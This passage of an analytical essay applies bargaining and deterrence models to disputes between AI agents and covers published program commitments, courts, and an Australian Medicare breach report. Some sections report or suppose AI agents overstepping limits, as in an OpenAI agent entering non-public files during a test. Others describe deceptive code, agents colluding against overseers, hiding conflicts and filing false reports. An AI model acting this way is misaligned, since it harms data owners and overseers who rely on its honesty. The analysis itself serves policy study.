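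The second condition removes this temptation. If B demands more than its 0.6, C stays out, and a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will no longer settle for less than 0.5, so B can get at most 0.5 and loses at least 0.1 by making the demand.

The condition must specify the date used to determine what each side held. Otherwise, A could seize something quickly, and B would lose its protection by asking for it back. The condition also gives A a reason to fake a demand from B, since one forged message could be enough to keep C out.

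### What A and B would have to check

A and B first need to know that C is running the program it published. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can replace its program with one that takes any action the player likes, and the opponent cannot distinguish the replacement from the original, pure program equilibria can produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. If C could make such a switch, A and B would again have to ask whether C would gain by joining.

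Testing C's program from outside does not solve this. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can still deviate on any input the tests did not cover, so tests work only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real situation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points to cryptographic methods for checking what an agent has computed. But even a perfect check of C's program is of little use if C can replace the program afterwards.

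A and B must also understand what the code does. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, but C can reduce this problem by publishing a program short enough to analyse.

C must also have the means to carry out its commitment. Suppose its help lowers a challenger's chance of winning by 0.4 if C defends one state, but by only 0.2 if it defends two at once. If A has a share of 0.2, it would not attack alone, because fighting would be worth only 0.1. If another challenger attacked at the same time, fighting would be worth 0.3 to A, more than its share, even though C's program would run as published in both cases. C could reassure B by setting aside resources for B's defence alone.

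Who attacked first may be the hardest thing to establish. Russia used unmarked soldiers in Crimea, and the European Union's inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia reported more than a year after the fighting. A program committed to defending the victim has to identify the attacker in time to act.

Suppose B can attack and try to make it look as though A did, succeeding with probability f. Attacking is then worth 0.3 + 0.4f to B. If B has 0.4 of the good, it will attack when f is above 0.25, so C's program would encourage the aggression it was meant to prevent.

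C also has to decide what the program should do when the evidence is unclear, and this default can matter a lot. Critch's program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and its mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two play each other, Critch's program defects and its mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions. Critch's program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

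The trusting program loses here because it cannot prove a true fact within its limit. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. If C's program stays out unless it can prove that A attacked, A has a reason to attack in a way that leaves little evidence. If C's program joins unless it can prove that B attacked, B has that reason instead.

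### Private information and public proof

A cannot learn B's cost of fighting from C's program, even if the program is perfectly reliable. In the earlier example, where that cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, A demanded 0.65 and ran a 25 percent risk of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proposed that programs could disclose private information conditionally.

In the example, B refuses the demand of 0.65 if its cost of fighting is below 0.05. Proving that its cost is low would not help B by itself, because A could then demand just enough to leave B no better off than fighting. B's program could instead reveal the proof only if A's program would respond by lowering the demand to 0.6. A would then get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from a fight, and B would also do better than by fighting. A would still demand 0.65 from every B that offered no proof, and all of them would accept, so the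 risk of war would fall to zero.

Zhu and colleagues object that this approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical.

Public proof may also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without further information, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. The paper then adds an AI adviser that knows the defender's type, tries to help the defender, and can publicly prove what it knows.

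If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the adviser stays silent. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. On average, the defender gets −3.5. It would do better if the adviser could commit beforehand to revealing nothing.

The AI in that model gives information and does not intervene, but published commitments to defend others could have the same effect. Suppose half of all protectors would defend the states they protect, but challengers can't tell which half. Each challenger has 0.25 of the good and values a fight at 0.3, so every protected state has to concede 0.05 to avoid a fight.

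If protectors can publish proof that they will defend their partners, the willing ones will do so to save their partners from conceding. Challengers then know that protectors who publish nothing will stay out, so they value a fight against those protectors' partners at 0.5 and can extract a concession of 0.25. The average concession rises from 0.05 to 0.125. The protectors could prevent this by agreeing never to publish, but each willing one would have a reason to break the agreement.

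### Tests with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and 84.2 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

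Suppose C's program would defend B, and A and B each have an 88 percent chance of reading it correctly. If their errors are independent, there is an 11 percent chance that B expects help while A expects none. A then insists on 0.5 and B concedes at most 0.3, so no deal is possible. If they used the same model to read the code, they would be more likely to make the same mistake, but a shared mistake would still leave a deal possible.

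Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, then revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. According to another model used as a judge, only the agents told to deceive made much use of code designed to mislead.

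The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and far less afterwards, when they relied mainly on past behaviour. If AI agents generally do this, a newly published commitment may have little effect on a challenger that has watched C stay out of earlier disputes.

The researchers then used the results to simulate which kinds of agent would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over. Making code readable was therefore not enough to ensure that honest programs won.

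*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when told about a promise or contract. It uses 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios, each based on a simple two-player game. In a test of six models, adding a contract raised the share of choices with the best combined outcome for both players by only 3 percentage points. Adding a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each player raised it by 31 points.

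Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does (a crash). Crashes rose from 6 to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with non-binding messages. After learning that the other player would give way, the models often refused to do so.

The test only described these contracts in the prompt, with no code to enforce them, so the models may have doubted that they were binding. The result also concerns promises to yield, whereas C promises to fight. It is still a warning for B, because B may refuse to give way if it expects A to back down.

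Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on partial transparency, in which each program gets only some information about its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution. They do not regard this as good news, because cooperation in their game represents AI systems colluding against the people who oversee them.

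### Extortion and commitments nobody can recall

C could turn its program into a tool for extortion by changing one line, so that it acts against A unless A pays. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents able to make credible commitments can also make credible threats. They give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can prove that paying will restore the victim's files.

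Challengers can publish programs too. Suppose A commits to attack unless it gets at least 0.25 of the good, while B commits to concede no more than 0.2. No split satisfies both commitments, so the programs will start a war even though the bargaining range still runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Each side has a reason to commit first and force the other to adjust, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as a "commitment race".

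A commitment that nobody can revoke is also dangerous if it rests on a mistake. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

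C can weigh this danger against the benefit of deterrence. Suppose B's survival is worth 0.5 to C, and C would lose 0.4 by joining a war. If A attacks and C stays out, A wins with probability 0.6, so C loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. If the program forces C to join, A wins with probability only 0.2, but C's average loss rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent without the program, publishing it is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance below 6 percent. The chance would have to fall further if false alarms could also trigger the program.

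Hammond and colleagues propose several remedies:

- keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions
- designing agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change
- building institutions, such as agent identifiers that let agents acquire reputations, and rules on liability
- monitoring agents in ways that protect privacy
- letting agents inspect or simulate one another

A commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot stop it. But C can usually deter A without being certain to intervene. If A has 0.4 of the good, it will not attack as long as q is at least 0.25. A human who approved intervention in three cases out of four would leave q at 0.75, which is more than enough. The veto undermines deterrence only when A has very little to lose. If A has only 0.15, it will attack unless q is at least 0.875.

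Renegotiation is riskier for B because A could use it to pay C to stay out of a fight. Suppose C would lose 0.15 by joining and gain 0.2, for a net gain of 0.05. If C stayed out, the value of a fight to A would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. A could therefore offer C any amount between 0.05 and 0.4 to stay out, and both would gain at B's expense.

B would be safer if C could change the program only with B's consent. Zhu and colleagues tested a system in which agents propose actions and are bound only if all of them agree. If A has a vote, this rule can't be used to create C's commitment, because A would never agree. But if only B and C have votes, the rule would stop C from accepting payment to drop its promise without B's consent.

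### Another AI system as the protector

If C is an AI system, it may be able to act before A has secured what it seized. This would reduce the advantage of a quick seizure, but it would also give C less time to discover if A had not actually attacked.

A would also need to know whether C, the AI system, would help B without a published commitment. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Those agents were working towards a shared goal, so this is weak evidence that an AI system would make sacrifices for another with a different owner. But if A knew that B and C ran on the same model, A might reasonably expect C to help even if C's published program did not mention B.

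The transparency that would let C prove its commitment to B would let A and C collude just as easily. If A and C can read each other's code, they can make a reliable agreement to divide B's share between them. B would therefore have to check every program C was running, including any that dealt only with A.

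## Governments and courts as expected interveners between AI agents

Two AI agents in a dispute would have to forecast what a court or regulator would do, because courts and regulators do not decide by running published computer code. Scholars have studied such forecasts in disputes between people, firms and states. We can only infer whether their findings apply to AI agents acting for owners.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a court

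Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, argued that divorce law affects couples who settle out of court because each spouse negotiates with a claim to whatever a court would award if the talks failed. Most divorcing couples do settle, and probably fewer than 10 percent of American divorces at the time involved a contested case.

In their example, a couple has to divide shares worth $10,000, and going to court would cost each spouse $1,000. If the court is certain to split the shares evenly, each spouse would get $4,000 by litigating and should refuse any settlement worth less. The husband can therefore get between $4,000 and $6,000 in a settlement, which is the bargaining range for p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1. If a new law entitled him to 70 percent of the shares, he could get between $6,000 and $8,000 without anyone going to court.

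Real court decisions are harder to predict, and Mnookin and Kornhauser cite a suggestion that litigants typically overestimate their chances. If both spouses overestimate theirs, no division may satisfy them both, just as two states, A and B, may find no deal when B is much more confident than A that C will help.

The spouse who can more easily bear the costs of a lawsuit also has an advantage. This could matter a great deal between AI agents if one owner can prepare cases very cheaply. If litigation cost A $200 and B $2,000, and the court would still split the shares evenly, A could get between $4,800 and $7,000 in a settlement.

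*The Elusive Shadow of the Law* treats the law's effect on private negotiations as an open question. It uses interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people to examine whether that effect depends on how they framed their claims, how their lawyers were involved and where they got information. An AI agent might likewise overlook the law if its instructions present a dispute as a technical problem.

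Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, modelled two bargainers who take turns making offers. Either can end the talks by imposing a settlement, for example through a court or a war. Imposing a settlement has a cost for each side, which only that side knows. Powell calls a bargainer dissatisfied if it prefers an imposed settlement to what it would get if nobody could impose one. If neither side is dissatisfied, the option to impose a settlement has no effect. If one is, the other effectively makes a single best offer, and the dissatisfied side either accepts it or imposes a settlement.

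As a simplified example, suppose A would get 0.4 of the good without courts. Going to court would cost B 0.1 and A between 0 and 0.2.

| A's chance of winning in court | B's offer to A | Risk of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 25% |

There is no trial if the court would on average give A only what A would get anyway. As A's case improves, the chance of a trial rises until B starts to increase its offer, and then stays the same, as in the neutrality result. Powell found more generally that a stronger case for the plaintiff never makes a trial less likely if both sides are indifferent to risk.

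### Why a ruling can draw concessions

Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, compared mediation with arbitration and court rulings in disputes between states. Arbitration and court rulings made both challengers and their targets much more likely to concede, even when the concessions were large and one-sided. Mediation increased only minor concessions by challengers.

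The paper gives two reasons why parties resist making concessions. A target may fear that the challenger will not keep the deal, and a legal process reduces this commitment problem. A challenger's leaders mainly need political cover, because they can defend a retreat at home more easily if a third party called for it. Legal settlement helped most with one-sided concessions when earlier attempts to manage the dispute had failed and left the two sides distrustful.

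An AI agent has no voters, but its owner may have shareholders or a manager who would question a concession. A court ruling could help the owner justify conceding, and it could reassure B that giving A access to one server won't lead A to demand access to another. But states usually have to consent before an international court can hear their case, so those that go to court may already be more willing to concede. The effect on concessions could be smaller in a domestic court, where one party can sue another without its consent.

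*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2011) is more favourable to mediation, finding that it works better than other kinds of outside intervention, including coercion, when it aims to give the disputants missing information. Both findings can be true if mediators are good at helping parties who don't know each other's limits, but courts are better when the problem is that the parties don't trust each other's promises.

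A settlement may also hold without enforcement. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports experiments in which people often avoided conflict by sticking to the outcome of a procedure that did not bind them. AI agents told to maximise an owner's profit may be less likely to stick to such an outcome.

### When breaking an agreement pays

If an AI agent cares only about its owner's payoff, it will keep an agreement when the expected cost of enforcement is larger than the gain from breaking it. Let g be that gain and q the chance that a court takes the gain back and imposes a penalty f. D is the discount for delay, so a loss of 1 after the delay counts as D today. This is a standard way to reason about deterrence, applied here to AI agents. Breaking the agreement pays if

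g > D·q·(g + f)

Let g = 1, q = 0.5 and f = 1.5. If enforcement is immediate, D is 1 and the right-hand side is 1.25, so the agent keeps the agreement. If delay reduces D to 0.7, the right-hand side falls to 0.875 and the agent breaks the agreement. To deter the agent despite the delay, the court would have to raise q above 0.57 or f above 1.86.

D reflects both impatience and the risk that the owner can't be made to pay by the time a court acts. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the owner goes out of business or moves its money out of reach, D falls to about 0.7 after seven months. Courts can offset impatience by adding interest to what the owner owes, but interest doesn't help if the court can't collect.

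The agent may also give the penalty less weight than its owner does, for example because its instructions reward completing a task and don't mention fines. If it gives the penalty half its true weight, the right-hand side is again 0.875, even with immediate enforcement.

When courts are slow, people may act on their own instead of suing. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe fathers who withhold support payments and mothers who obstruct visits. Neither tactic is legally valid, but each can work faster and more cheaply than a lawsuit. An AI agent might similarly respond to a broken agreement by cutting off the other agent's access to data, which could start the open conflict that courts are meant to prevent.

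Mnookin and Kornhauser also explain why a father might prefer to pay child support monthly, even if he accepts the total. If the mother obstructs his visits, he can stop paying. Two AI agents could likewise exchange data for computing time in small instalments, so that neither gains much by cheating on any one.

### A state that would shut down both agents

A government may care more about ending a conflict between AI agents than about who wins it. Suppose it would shut down both agents if they fought openly, which would cost each owner 0.2 of the disputed good on top of the usual costs of fighting. The table applies the earlier bargaining model to this case. The ranges assume that fighting would cost B 0.1 without the shutdown, while the last two columns assume that this cost is between 0 and 0.2 and that only B knows it.

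| What both sides expect | Bargaining range for A's share | A's demand | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government action | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 25% |
| A 50% chance of help for B | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 25% |
| A 50% chance of shutting down both | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |

The threat to shut down both agents widens the bargaining range at both ends, as does Wolford's great power that takes a share from any winner. The threat prevents conflict in this example, but it also lets A demand more, because B has more to lose by refusing. A neutral government could therefore still leave B worse off.

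The threat also gives both agents a reason to hide a conflict. If the government would help B, reporting an attack could lower A's chance of winning by 0.4, so B would want to report it. If the government would shut down both agents, reporting would leave B worse off by 0.2. B would then usually keep quiet, unless a shutdown would stop A from completing a seizure that would leave B even worse off. If secrecy reduced the chance of a shutdown to 10 percent, the risk of conflict would be 15 percent.

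Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members all have a reason to stay silent. The authorities often waive punishment for the first member to confess. A government could likewise waive punishment for the first agent to report a conflict, although this would reward an agent that attacked and then reported its victim.

### Finding the agent and its owner

Courts can act against an AI agent's owner only if they can find out who the owner is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents are not legal entities and propose ways to link their actions to people or companies, which are. They compare such a link to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's identity private and reveal it only when necessary, for instance for legal action.

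They also propose giving each running agent an identifier. If an agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, investigators could use the identifiers to trace the sub-agents back to it. Both measures would raise q, but less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and attackers could steal identifiers or use them to choose targets.

A company that runs an agent may not see the harm the agent does elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest letting agents report incidents involving other agents. These reports could also help expose harm by agents that people run on their own computers. But agents could flood such a system with false reports, and attackers could use it to distract regulators. In a dispute, B could file a false report to bring the government in against A.

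Chan and colleagues' proposal for reversing an agent's actions comes closest to a procedure for settling disputes between agents. Two users could agree in advance to undo a transaction if an independent third party found that one agent had manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards. In the earlier example with D = 0.7, suppose the third party had a 50 percent chance of taking back the gain immediately, while the penalty still came late. The expected loss would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.025, which just exceeds the gain of 1 and so would deter the agent.

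However, physical injuries and the copying of secrets cannot be undone. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals create moral hazard, because developers and users would have less reason to supervise their agents.

These are proposals, but some legal powers already exist. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not use these powers to decide which of two agents' owners is entitled to a disputed good.

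Ordinary law can also make a company liable for what its AI system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small claim about bad advice, so it is a weak guide to how courts would treat an agent that broke into a rival's systems against its owner's instructions.

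### How long one breach took to come to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending for an internal test. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

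Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents that the government released in November. The case is evidence about how quickly people detect such a breach. It doesn't show whether the threat of punishment deters one, because this was not a dispute between agents and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the agent to break in.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
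|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

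The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an address for security tips from the public.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The chance of detection therefore depended largely on the company whose agent was responsible. In a dispute between two owners, that company might have gained from the breach, which would give it less reason to report it.

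Detection can be much faster. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. If each day of delay reduces the weight of a future loss by 1 percent, D is 0.98 after two days and 0.43 after 83. In the earlier example, the threat of enforcement would deter a breach if the delay were two days but not if it were 83, even if the court acted as soon as it learned of the breach.

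It was also unclear how the law would apply once the government knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a task force would examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law was suited to AI. If two agents' owners faced the same uncertainty, each owner might expect a court to rule in its favor.

The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering whether to require companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI has said it would welcome such a requirement. But a company that cared only about penalties would report a breach only if the expected penalty for hiding it were higher. If an unreported breach had a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for hiding it would have to be more than nine times the penalty for the breach itself. A government could lower the extra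 penalty needed by making unreported breaches easier to discover or by punishing companies less if they report promptly.
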